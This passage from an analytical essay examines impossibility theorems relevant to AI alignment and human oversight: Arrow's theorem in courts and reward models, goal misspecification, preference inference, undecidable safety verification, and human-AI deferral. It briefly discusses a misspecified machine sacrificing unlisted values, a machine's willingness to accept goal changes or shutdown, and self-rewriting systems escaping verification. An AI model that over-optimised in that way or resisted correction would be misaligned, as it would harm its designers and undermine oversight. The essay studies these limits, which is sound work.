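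A court with several judges combines their views in every case it decides. In 1982 Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a federal appeals judge, used Arrow's theorem to answer critics who accused the US Supreme Court of inconsistency. He argued that the majority's decisions can be inconsistent with each other even when each justice is consistent, so the critics were asking for something that no court of nine can guarantee.

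The commission's cycle shows how this could happen. If three judges ranked three legal doctrines as the commission's members ranked the policies, and each case required a choice between two doctrines, the court would prefer A to B in one case, B to C in another and C to A in a third. Following precedent would remove the cycle, because after the first two cases the court would treat A's priority over C as settled. But if the case about A and C had come up earlier, a different doctrine would have ranked first. Precedent would make the court consistent, though the law would then depend on which litigants happened to sue first.

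A majority of judges can also accept each reason for a verdict while a majority rejects the verdict itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces the study of such cases to work by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager in 1986. Suppose a defendant owes damages only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge thinks both are true, another thinks the contract was valid but he didn't break it, and a third thinks he broke its terms but it wasn't valid. Two of the three judges accept each claim, but only the first would award damages. The defendant therefore wins if the judges vote on the verdict directly, but loses if they vote on each issue and derive the verdict from the results.

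Easterbrook's argument shows that judges who are each consistent can together produce inconsistent law. It doesn't show that any particular contradiction arose that way, because judges also retire, change their minds and make mistakes. It does undermine the idea that a panel of human deciders is exempt from Arrow's theorem, though a panel of three programs that voted by majority would have the same problem.

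### Ways around the theorem

Getting around Arrow's theorem requires dropping a condition or adding information. The most natural way for a rule-setter is to notice that some combinations of rankings won't occur. Suppose three commissioners must set the COMPAS score above which a court treats defendants as high-risk. One favors 4, another 7 and the third 9, and each likes a cutoff less the further it lies from her favorite in either direction. Then 7 beats each of the others by two votes to one. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that when an odd number of voters have preferences of this shape, which economists call single-peaked, majority voting never cycles and the middle voter's favorite wins.

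Discussion can help create such preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence from Christian List and colleagues that deliberation sometimes brings people's rankings closer to a common scale. This gives rule-setters a reason to talk before they vote, though a computer could count the votes. But if the commissioners must choose a fairness criterion as well as a cutoff, they may have no single scale to agree on.

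Another approach is to use strength of preference. Arrow excluded it because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person feels avoids an impossibility only if the measurements are comparable between people, so that one member's strong objection to a policy can outweigh two members' mild support. A rule can then, for instance, add up everyone's gains and losses or favor whoever would be worst off.

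A machine can do that arithmetic as easily as a person can, but both need a common scale, which neither can derive from the rankings. An official who meets people face to face may sense distress that a form would not record, but she may also be swayed by whoever complains most eloquently. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

If an odd number of people grade each option "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", ranking the options by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, once they are restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged this possibility in a 2012 interview. But people must mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If one person's "acceptable" may be another's "terrible", the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result applies.

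Rule-setters can also tolerate small violations, as Bell and colleagues proposed for fairness criteria. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) score a voting rule on independence by removing one candidate at a time and measuring how much the order of the others changes. A second score measures how far the result respects majorities. They used both scores to compare five rules, including Scotland's single transferable vote, on ballots from 1,070 Scottish local elections. The Borda count consistently scored highest on both. Voters cast those ballots under the single transferable vote, so the results can't show how they would vote if a Borda count gave them a reason to put a strong rival last.

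Finally, a rule can drop the requirement to rank every option. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) proposes that an AI system should respect the comparisons on which society generally agrees, and accepts that these will not cover every choice. This leaves open what the system should do in the remaining cases.

### Cycles in population ethics

Eckersley, who wants high-stakes systems to represent uncertainty about their goals explicitly, hoped that Arrow's theorem might not constrain AI systems. He suggested that they might be able to compare people's preferences and might not need to guard against strategic voting. The first suggestion is Sen's way around the theorem, which people can use too, and the second concerns Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem more than Arrow's. Eckersley was more worried about cases where there may be no satisfactory trade-off, however much a system knows about what people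 want.

His main examples come from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. In the simplest, four principles about populations each look hard to reject:

1. Start with a world of people who all have excellent lives. Make them slightly better off and add a vast number of other people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't make the world worse, since everyone already there gains and the newcomers have lives worth living.
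2. Now level everyone down to a welfare just above that of the newcomers. If the newcomers are numerous enough, this world is at least as good as the last, because it is equal and nearly everyone has gained.
3. Raise everyone's welfare a little, so that it is still very low. This is better, since everyone gains and equality remains.
4. Yet some world of excellent lives is at least as good as any world of lives barely worth living, however many there are. Choose that world as the starting point, and it is at least as good as the final one.

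The first three principles imply that the final world is better than the starting one, and the fourth implies that it is not. So no complete ranking of the four worlds can satisfy all four principles.

Eckersley's remedy is to let the ranking contain gaps, and he proves that one gap is never enough. In a three-step cycle, one principle requires A to be better than B, another requires B to be better than C, and a third requires C to be better than A. A system that accepts the first two requirements must conclude that A is better than C, so it can't call A and C incomparable, and it violates the third requirement. The bursary officer must therefore leave at least two of the three comparisons uncertain, and the same argument works for a cycle of any length.

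He also considers a system that attaches probabilities to its comparisons. Let z be the probability it gives to A being better than B, and also to B being better than C. Each of these judgments is wrong with probability 1 − z, so both are right with probability at least 1 − 2(1 − z), or 2z − 1. Whenever both are right, A is better than C and the last requirement fails. The system thus expects to violate each of the first two requirements with probability 1 − z, and the last with probability at least 2z − 1. Raising z reduces the first figure and increases the second. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

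1 − z = 2z − 1, so z = 2/3

At that point each requirement has a 1/3 chance of being violated, and no choice of probabilities can bring all three below 1/3. For a cycle of n steps the bound is 1/n, so for Arrhenius's four worlds it is 1/4. In the three-step case, a system reaches the bound by giving equal credence to the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which are the rankings of Condorcet's three voters.

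The bound gets weaker as cycles get longer. With a twenty-step cycle, a system could be 95% confident in every requirement. It would still have to act, and Eckersley accepts that any decision rule built on such probabilities will sometimes violate a principle, if only by doing nothing. He hopes the rule will at least not sacrifice the same principle every time.

Learning goals from people doesn't avoid the problem if the trained network still produces a complete ranking, because the supervisors' own choices contain the same conflicts. Someone who compares neighboring worlds in Arrhenius's sequence may give four sensible answers that form a cycle. Eckersley suggests that a system that can't rank its options could ask for supervision, search harder for a clearly better action, or do research to break the tie. A designer could have the system refer every unranked pair to a person, and the philosopher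 Ruth Chang thinks such hard choices are where human input belongs. But nothing in Eckersley's theorems suggests that the person will rank the pair correctly.

### Training AI on people's preferences

To train a language model on human feedback, developers usually ask annotators to mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. They then fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a single score, to predict the annotators' choices, and train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. When annotators disagree because their values differ, the reward model combines their preferences, whether or not its designers think of it as a voting system.

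In 2023 Abhilash Mishra applied Arrow's and Sen's theorems to this method and concluded that no democratic voting procedure could align a model with everybody. The next year Vincent Conitzer and colleagues were more hopeful, and in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* they treated voting theory as a source of better rules. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show that standard training already ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would, if data is unlimited and the reward model can give any answer any score. Answers are ranked by how often each would beat another answer drawn at random.

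Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to both alternatives, so X wins 60% of its comparisons. But Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, or 70% on average, so the reward model scores Y highest. If the annotators had never seen Z, it would have scored X highest. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers first replace the annotators' split votes with the majority's choice. The procedure then becomes a different rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. This changes the winner from Y to X, even if the engineer regards the step as cleaning the data.

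Y may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. The worry is that somebody chose compromise over majority rule without knowing it. The scores can also depend on how many near-copies of an answer the model generated, because each copy counts as another opponent.

Real reward models can do worse than a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues about reward models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model can rank one answer below another even though every annotator preferred it, because the same weights must fit all the comparisons, and other comparisons can shift them enough to reverse the ranking. The Borda count always respects unanimity, so Arrow's theorem does not explain this failure. A person with a list of ballots would avoid the mistake, but so would a short program that counted them.

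Machines can escape the impossibility theorems by using strength of preference, but not with the data that developers usually collect. With one comparison per annotator, developers can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly between people who feel strongly on opposite sides. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per annotator are enough under mild conditions, and that response times also contain information about how strongly people feel. Adding up these strengths still requires assuming that all annotators' strengths are on the same scale.

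When majorities cycle, a developer can train the model to randomize among answers instead of seeking a single best one. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other set beats on average in majority comparisons. For Condorcet's cycle, it gives each option a one-in-three chance. If one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks it. Some training methods aim for maximal lotteries. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that, under a standard model of how annotators choose, these methods come as close to the best average satisfaction as any method can with one comparison per annotator. A lottery might be fine for choosing a chatbot's tone. A bursary officer could also use one, but she might find it awkward to explain to the applicants who were turned down.

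Randomizing has its own drawback when people regard some options as unacceptable. Habib and colleagues imagine several groups, each of which accepts only its own preferred action, and a policy that gives every action an equal chance. Each group will then sometimes see the system take an action the group considers wrong. Habib and colleagues attribute the even split to Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, but that theorem is about misreporting preferences and doesn't imply an even split. A developer could instead always choose one group's action, which would satisfy that group but be unacceptable to all the others every time. A human decider would also have to choose between randomizing and always favoring one group.

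AI systems could also debate each other. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two language-model agents negotiate over scarce hospital resources for eight fictional patients at a time. One agent followed an ethical framework, and in some runs the other was instructed to favor certain demographic groups over clinical need. After three rounds, the joint allocation could satisfy fairness criteria that neither agent's own proposal met. Chaki and colleagues acknowledge that negotiation "navigates rather than resolves" Arrow's constraint. The experiment had no human negotiators for comparison, but it suggests that people are not the only ones who can negotiate a tolerable compromise.

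### Who picks the aggregation rule

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that developers cannot avoid moral choices by putting the question of which values are right to a vote, as some hope to. Somebody must still decide whose views count, how to collect and weigh them, and which rule combines them. Seth Baum (2020) had already argued in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers must make these decisions at the start and cannot "let the AI figure it out".

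The X, Y and Z example supports them, since the same votes gave two different winners. Baum and Slavkovik's own example is a program that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a famous image of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Removing the post protects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Keeping it preserves the document at the expense of her dignity, and also respects the picture's public domain status in their example. If the program counts points in favor, it keeps the post by two to one. If any serious objection can veto an option, neither option is permissible. A human moderator would need such a rule too, even if she never stated it.

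Using a fair procedure to choose the rule doesn't end the regress, because people must then agree on what makes a procedure fair. Großmann (2026) raises this objection in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* to the proposal that AI should follow whatever principles a fair process produces, though he finds the proposal more plausible than assuming one correct set of values. The regress needn't prevent decisions in practice. People who disagree about bail policy often accept the same legislature, and a settled procedure with known flaws may be good enough to act on.

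All of these are decisions for the people who set the rules. Baum and Slavkovik come closest to supporting a human role in individual cases when they argue that some choices don't belong to the group. Someone who objects to nudity may want her own phone to block such pictures whatever other users think, and a hospital may let a doctor's judgment override a triage system's. But such vetoes can also cause problems. Sen proved in 1970 that if at least two people each have the final say over some matter of their own, then for some combinations of preferences the group must either rank the options in a cycle or reject an option that everyone prefers to the one chosen. A hospital can reasonably accept that risk for the sake of a doctor's responsibility to her patients.

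## Proofs about specifying and verifying goals

Even when people agree on what a system should do, they still have to write it as instructions and check that the system follows them. Both tasks have proven limits. Arguments for human control often conflate three claims about these tasks: that no finite list of goals covers every case, that nobody can infer a person's goals from her behavior without assumptions, and that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program is safe.

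Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, conflates the claim that safety can't be fully specified with the claim that it can't be feasibly verified. Yao argues that engineers turn to machine learning because they can't write down every safety rule, yet they would need all the rules to produce the examples that make learning safe. Yao supports this with a proof that checking a system for safety is intractable in the worst case. But the proof assumes a function that scores how harmful each output is, and anyone who had that function would already have the complete specification that Yao considers impossible.

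### Leaving something off the list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who wants more of several attributes of the world but names only some of them in the goals she gives a machine. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the machine can raise one only by lowering another. It keeps raising its score on the attributes she named.

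The paper's example is a platform that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and total value is their sum. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, the platform starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and the designer tells the machine to maximize revenue plus quality.

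| | Start | Best point for the designer | Where the machine stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Engagement quality | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diversity | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Well-being | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Machine's score | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Total value | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

The designer gains at first, but the machine continues past the best point because it can still raise its score by taking attention away from diversity and well-being, and she ends up worse off than she began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise its score. If an omitted attribute can fall without limit, and if pushing any attribute to an extreme eventually does more harm than good, total value will also fall without limit.

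The proof doesn't depend on how the machine optimizes, so it would also cover a human manager who pursued the same two targets as relentlessly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a machine's goal to a contract, which can't provide for every situation either. Employees usually fill the gaps from law, custom and common sense, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can do the same. A human manager might well run the platform better than the machine because she knows things nobody wrote into her contract, but a machine could have that knowledge too.

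### Changing the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a result that favors human involvement. Suppose the designer inspects the platform at regular intervals, and each time can give the machine a new goal or switch it off. In each new goal, she should name the attributes on which a little extra attention would currently add the most value. At the start, extra attention to revenue or quality adds seven times as much value as extra attention to diversity or well-being, so she should name revenue and quality. By the time all four attributes reach 5, that advantage is gone. If she keeps updating the goal this way, total value rises until so many attributes tie for most valuable that she cannot name them all.

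The guarantee has demanding conditions. The machine must not be wasteful, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as raising a named one requires. It must change the world slowly relative to the time between inspections. The designer must know the state of every attribute and how much she values it, although some attributes, such as community well-being, are extremely hard to measure. The machine must also let her change its goal, a problem that is the subject of a separate model called the off-switch game. If the machine may be wasteful, the best result she can guarantee is to gain nothing, by switching it off at once.

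This is a good argument for a rule-setter who keeps revising the rule, but not for a case decider, since the designer never approves individual recommendations. The theorem also doesn't show that only a person could update the goal. The model assumes that the designer's values are the ones that count and that only she knows them. A program that could measure those values as well as she can could update the goal for her.

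A machine that left every omitted attribute unchanged would also avoid the damage, without any updates to its goal. But the designer would need a way to stop it from changing attributes she had failed to list. In the model, a machine with this restriction and a designer who keeps updating its goal eventually reach the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave cases where the human reasons badly or several people disagree for later work.

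### Whether harm escapes every definition

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) makes the more sweeping claim that no system can contain a complete definition of harm. Young measures, in bits, how uncertain someone would be about whether an outcome is harmful, and how much of this uncertainty a system's specification removes. A perfect specification would remove all of it, but according to Young none can, because harm is external to the specification and must therefore contain information the specification lacks.

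That last step assumes the conclusion. If somebody tosses a fair coin in another room and a clerk correctly records each result, the coin is external to the record, yet the record removes the entire one bit of uncertainty about each toss. Young would have to show that, unlike with the coin, every possible record leaves some uncertainty about harm, but offers only a two-line proof sketch, which doesn't show this. Young concedes that others could challenge the assumptions about external reference.

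The examples are more persuasive than the theorem. A hospital may have to choose between treating one severely injured patient and five with moderate injuries, and people who agree on every medical fact can still disagree about which choice does less harm. Young suggests using such disagreement to estimate the uncertainty. A doctor would also fail by that measure, since she can't agree with everyone. Young replies that AI systems act faster, on a larger scale and in more areas of life than doctors, and have no natural grounding in human values. These may be good reasons for caution, but they don't come from information theory.

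Specifications also go out of date. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds, which seems harmless until a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar interaction. A scientist who approved the work would not have known about the pathogen either. Views about what is acceptable also change, partly influenced by AI systems. Both kinds of change are reasons for somebody to keep revising the rules, much as the designer of the platform does.

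### Reading goals from behavior

If people can't list their goals, a machine might try to learn them by watching what they do. Suppose a program studies a judge who keeps overriding a risk score to release young defendants. She may value giving young people a second chance, in which case the program should imitate her, or she may underestimate the risk they pose, in which case it should correct her.

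*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a person's behavior alone can't determine her goals. The proof models a person as a set of goals plus a planner, which is the skills, habits and biases that turn goals into actions. For any behavior, one possible planner produces it whatever the goals are, so the behavior is compatible with any goals. Further observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes we know what the person would do in every situation. Brcic and Yampolskiy classify results of this kind as indistinguishability problems, in which different causes produce the same data, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

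Scientists often prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would generate an explanation, and find that this measure favors absurd ones. One such explanation is that the judge wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, and another is that she wants precisely whatever she does. Either takes hardly more code than a description of her behavior. Reversing both her goals and her planning in a sensible explanation also gives another of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and is systematically bad at getting it.

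A sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to describe her biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, can affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer but don't prove it.

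Asking the judge what she wants yields more behavioral data, since giving an answer is also behavior. People's statements about their values change with the order of the questions. In a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. So when a system consults a person, somebody still has to decide which of her answers reflect her goals and which are mistakes.

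People still infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions about what humans want and how they go wrong. Another judge may interpret the overrides better than a program would because she shares more of those assumptions. But designers can also build assumptions into a program, for instance that people mostly choose what they prefer, and have it learn the exceptions. Choosing those assumptions is again a job for a rule-setter.

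### Checking every program

Even if the specification is perfect, someone still has to check whether a program meets it. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to anything programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. Questions about a program's text, such as its length, are still easy to answer.

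*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses Turing's halting problem to show that no procedure can tell whether any given program is harmful. For any program, one can write a second that runs the first and then harms people. The second program is harmful if and only if the first one stops. A procedure that could recognize every harmful program could therefore also determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

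The title of "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" overstates the paper's result. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking every program that would harm people and running every program that wouldn't. A system could prevent harm by blocking every program, or by running only programs that come with a proof of safety, but it wouldn't meet this definition because it would also block harmless programs.

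### Giving the program to a human reviewer

A person who takes over from the checker has to answer the same question about the same program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upward for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. The safe stays closed forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still an open problem in November 2026. A test of every even number up to 2,000,004 found no counterexample. A human reviewer can read the code and run it for as long as she likes, but to certify that the safe will never open, she would have to prove the conjecture.

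The rule in this example, never to open the safe, is short and exact, so the only difficulty is verifying compliance. A reviewer who sees the safe open has proof of a violation, but a year of watching without incident can't rule out a violation tomorrow. If the rule is that every customer must eventually get an answer, watching can't even prove a violation, because a late answer may still arrive.

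A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would show that this one program is safe, but the theorem is about a method that identifies every safe program. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and eraser who follows strict rules "is in effect a universal machine". A reviewer who works through a checklist fits that description.

Programs like this one are rare unless somebody sets out to write them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs and found that about 1.6% of those whose behavior he could determine broke the rule about the safe. A test of 128 steps caught all of them. But programs written to run the checker on themselves and do the opposite of what it predicted defeated every checker that took less time than running the program for its full time limit.

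### Programs that engineers can verify

Nobody has to run arbitrary programs. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary neural networks always stop, because they do a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of fixed size. Given a rule for judging outputs, a checker could in principle try every input, but in practice there are far too many, since an input of only 100 bits has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible values.

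Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output against a rule as it appears and replacing any that fails with a harmless standard output, so that the combined system always satisfies the rule. A person could do the checking, but so could a program, and either would need a good rule. Because AI agents run a network in a loop that may never end, Melo and colleagues would also limit the number of steps. They stress that a guarantee of stopping makes it possible to check a system's alignment but doesn't make the system aligned.

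Engineers already use restrictions like these. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, whose verifier accepts an operating system extension only if it can prove the extension is safe. The verifier therefore rejects some safe extensions, and engineers accept this.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that checking one finite system isn't enough if the system can rewrite itself. No algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. Adding a second AI as a supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI would itself need an audit. But a rule-setter could forbid any rewrite without a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita rightly says that such restrictions sacrifice generality, though a hospital or a court might gladly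 accept that. The argument about supervisors also gives no reason to make a person the final supervisor, since nobody can prove that her judgment is safe either.

### What nobody can guarantee

Großmann combined many of these limits in November 2026 to argue that AI alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient. He accepts that engineers can solve narrow, well-specified problems under restricted conditions, but denies that anyone can guarantee that a complex system will meet its target in every situation it might face. Checking even simple properties of neural networks is intractable in the worst case. Automated monitors can pass suspicious behavior to human reviewers, which improves detection but is hard to do at scale. Even a system that fails only once in a million uses would fail 100 times a day if it handled 100 million requests a day.

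Großmann partly agrees with the objection that many applications don't need perfect behavior. He also discusses proposals for guarantees that hold if the designers' model of the world is accurate, but he thinks that is a lot to assume in an open environment. He seems right that general guarantees are out of reach. But people can't offer them either, so a choice between a person and a machine has to depend on how often each fails and how much damage the failures do.

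Even a system that met its target could cause harm through its effects on its surroundings. Großmann cites research on predictive policing, in which a program sends more police to an area, they record more crime there, and the program then sends still more. A reviewer who approved each day's patrols might find nothing wrong with any of them. Großmann wants institutions to monitor such effects continuously and to hold whoever deploys a system responsible for what it does.

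### The Lucas–Penrose argument

A reviewer could escape the limits on verification if human insight surpassed anything a program can do, as Lucas argued in 1961. Penrose developed the argument in books from 1989 and 1994. Both began with Kurt Gödel's proof that every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has a sentence, G, that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. So it doesn't prove G, which means that G is true. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, although the system can't prove it.

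Hilary Putnam had already found the gap in 1960. The mathematician has shown only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system can prove this conditional statement too. Putnam later added that a program with all the abilities of a human mathematician might be too complicated for anyone to tell whether it was consistent.

George Boolos doubted that people can see whether even the systems they rely on are consistent. Gottlob Frege trusted his own foundations for arithmetic until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him they contained a contradiction. Boolos suggested that today's mathematicians can't be certain they aren't in the same position with standard set theory.

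Solomon Feferman found technical errors in Penrose's 1994 version of the argument and thought it would fail even without them. He also found it implausible that the mind is a computer, but he didn't think Gödel's theorem helped to show that it isn't. David Chalmers attacked the assumption that people can know their own reasoning to be sound, which he argued leads to a contradiction whether or not the mind is a machine. If he is right, Lucas and Penrose need a different argument even if their conclusion is true.

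*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a narrower result with a similar construction. The construction starts with an AI system that says whether programs will stop, and that may abstain. Someone writes a program that asks the system whether that same program will stop, then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops otherwise. A system that never makes a false claim can't answer yes, so the program stops, and anybody who trusts the system can prove it. But the paper defines trusting a system as assuming that it never makes a false claim, so the human proof depends on that assumption.

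The same trick works on people. A program can email a human reviewer to ask whether it will stop, then wait a day for her reply. It runs forever if she replies that it will stop, and stops if she gives any other reply or none. She can never correctly certify that the program will stop, but a colleague or a second program can work out that it will by assuming that she makes no mistakes.

AI systems solved many open mathematical problems in 2026, so in practice these limits have not separated human mathematics from machine mathematics. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, recognizing that certain sentences are true wouldn't let a reviewer certify every safe program. If a program's safety depended on Goldbach's conjecture, for example, she still couldn't certify it until someone settled the conjecture.

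## Proofs about people and machines deciding together

Most arrangements with a human in the loop combine a person's work with a machine's. A hospital might let a program clear routine scans and send the rest to a doctor, or it might show the doctor the program's estimate before she decides. If the two make different mistakes, the combination might do better than either alone, or meet fairness criteria that neither can meet alone. Researchers have proved several results about when this is possible.

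### Passing some cases to a person

One way to divide the work is to let a program decide the cases it is sure about and pass the others to a person. Engineers often train such a program with a fixed penalty for every case it passes to the person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, object that this is equivalent to assuming the person is equally good at every case. A program may be bad at spotting melanomas that lack pigment, but it should still decide those cases if the doctor is even worse at them. In their method, learning to defer, the penalty depends on the person's likely error on each case, so the program learns to pass along the cases where the person would do better.

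Madras and colleagues tested this on the COMPAS data and on health records, using a second program as a stand-in for the person. In one test the stand-in had extra information but reversed its own answer for about 30% of younger defendants. It was less accurate overall than the first program, yet the best combination of the two was more accurate than either, because the first program learned to hand more of the older defendants' cases to the stand-in. A real judge might add less, because the stand-in's extra information was whether the defendant later committed a violent crime, which nobody knows at a bail hearing.

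The classifiers mentioned earlier, which meet every fairness criterion on the cases they keep, pass on cases for a different reason. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) has them pass on enough cases that the remaining people's scores have the same distribution in each group. If the scores are calibrated, the remaining people also have the same base rate in each group, so the fairness theorem allows all the criteria to hold together.

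Suppose a calibrated tool scores everyone's risk of reoffending as either 70% or 20%, and assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In Group A, 600 people score 70% and 400 score 20%, so half the group will reoffend. In Group B, 400 score 70% and 600 score 20%, so 40% will reoffend. The tool hands over 200 of Group A's high scorers and 200 of Group B's low scorers, picked at random. That leaves it with 400 high scorers and 400 low scorers in each group, and it flags the high scorers. Among the cases it keeps, its positive predictive value is 70%, its false positive rate 27% and its false negative rate 22% in both groups.

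The person gets the other 400 cases. Of her 200 people from Group A, 140 will reoffend, compared with 40 of her 200 from Group B. The gap in base rates is 50 points in her caseload, up from 10 in the tool's original caseload. If she has only the scores, she will probably jail everyone from Group A and release everyone from Group B, which is what the tool would have done without her. Even if she never makes a mistake, the false positive rate of the whole process will be 24% in Group A and 20% in Group B. So the theorem still applies to the whole process, as Canetti and colleagues acknowledge.

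When Canetti and colleagues applied the method to 5,278 defendants from Broward County, the tool had to hand over between about 25% and 36% of the cases to a judge, depending on how they split these cases between the groups. Most had very high or very low scores, where the tool was relatively confident. The judge would therefore get the cases whose removal equalises the tool's figures between the groups, which may not be the ones where she can help most. Some defendants might also stay in jail while waiting for her decision.

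### A calibrated score with a single cutoff

Calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that a set of decisions can come from calibrated scores and a single cutoff as long as, in each group, the people flagged have an average risk at or above the cutoff and the people not flagged have an average risk below it.

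The earlier example in which a court raised Group B's false positive rate meets this test. The false positive and false negative rates were both 40% in each group. In Group A, 60% of the people flagged and 40% of those not flagged would reoffend. In Group B, the figures were 50% and 31%. If the tool gives people these percentages as their scores, the scores are calibrated, and a judge who jails everyone scoring 45% or above will produce equal error rates in the two groups. The positive predictive values still differ, so the theorem about yes-or-no decisions holds.

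The guarantee holds only if the judge applies that cutoff and does nothing else. If she uses a cutoff of 55% instead, she will jail nobody from Group B, so that group's false positive rate will fall to zero while Group A's stays at 40%. If she releases a man because his sister has offered him a room, she may be right to, but the proof no longer covers her decisions. Reich and Vijaykumar can adapt the scores to a range of cutoffs, though this makes the scores somewhat less accurate. On the COMPAS data, with a cutoff of 54%, they removed the racial gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. They did this by blurring the scores, partly at random. So their result requires a person to take part in the decision but gives her no discretion, and discretion is usually the reason for wanting a person there.

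### Combining two predictions

A doctor who sees a program's estimate has to combine it with her own opinion. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) asked whether any fixed rule for doing this is safe. In their model, each party gives a calibrated probability that the answer is yes. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns these probabilities into a yes or a no, for instance by averaging them or following the more confident party. The strategy is reliable if it is always at least as accurate as the less accurate party, whatever the cases are like. It is non-collaborative if it effectively always follows the same party, except perhaps when another party is completely certain.

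Peng and colleagues prove that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative, even though reliability sounds like a low bar. If a strategy doesn't always follow the tool, it goes against the tool for some pair of probabilities. Around that pair, they construct a set of cases on which the strategy does worse than the tool and no better than the judge. If the strategy doesn't always follow the judge either, they construct a second set on which it does worse than the judge and no better than the tool. They then merge the two sets, and on the merged set the strategy does worse than both.

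This table shows such a set for the rule of following the more confident party.

| Defendants | Will reoffend | Tool's probability | Judge's probability | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 75% | 33% | Yes (wrong) |
| 6 | Yes | 75% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 33% | Yes |
| 2 | No | 33% | 75% | Yes (wrong) |
| 6 | Yes | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 33% | 100% | Yes |

The tool and the judge are both calibrated. For example, the tool gives eight defendants a 75% chance of reoffending, and six of them do. If the tool and the judge each predict reoffending above 50% and no reoffending below it, each makes three mistakes among the 18 defendants. The rule makes four mistakes, and averaging the two probabilities leads to the same four.

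The rule fails because a probability that is right on average can be badly wrong in the cases where the other party disagrees. For example, neither of the two defendants who get 75% from the tool and 33% from the judge reoffends. A calibrated probability of 100% can't be wrong in this way, because if everyone in a group reoffends, so does everyone in any part of it. But even 95% isn't high enough to rule it out, because the people who don't reoffend may all be among the cases where the rule follows the party that gave the 95%.

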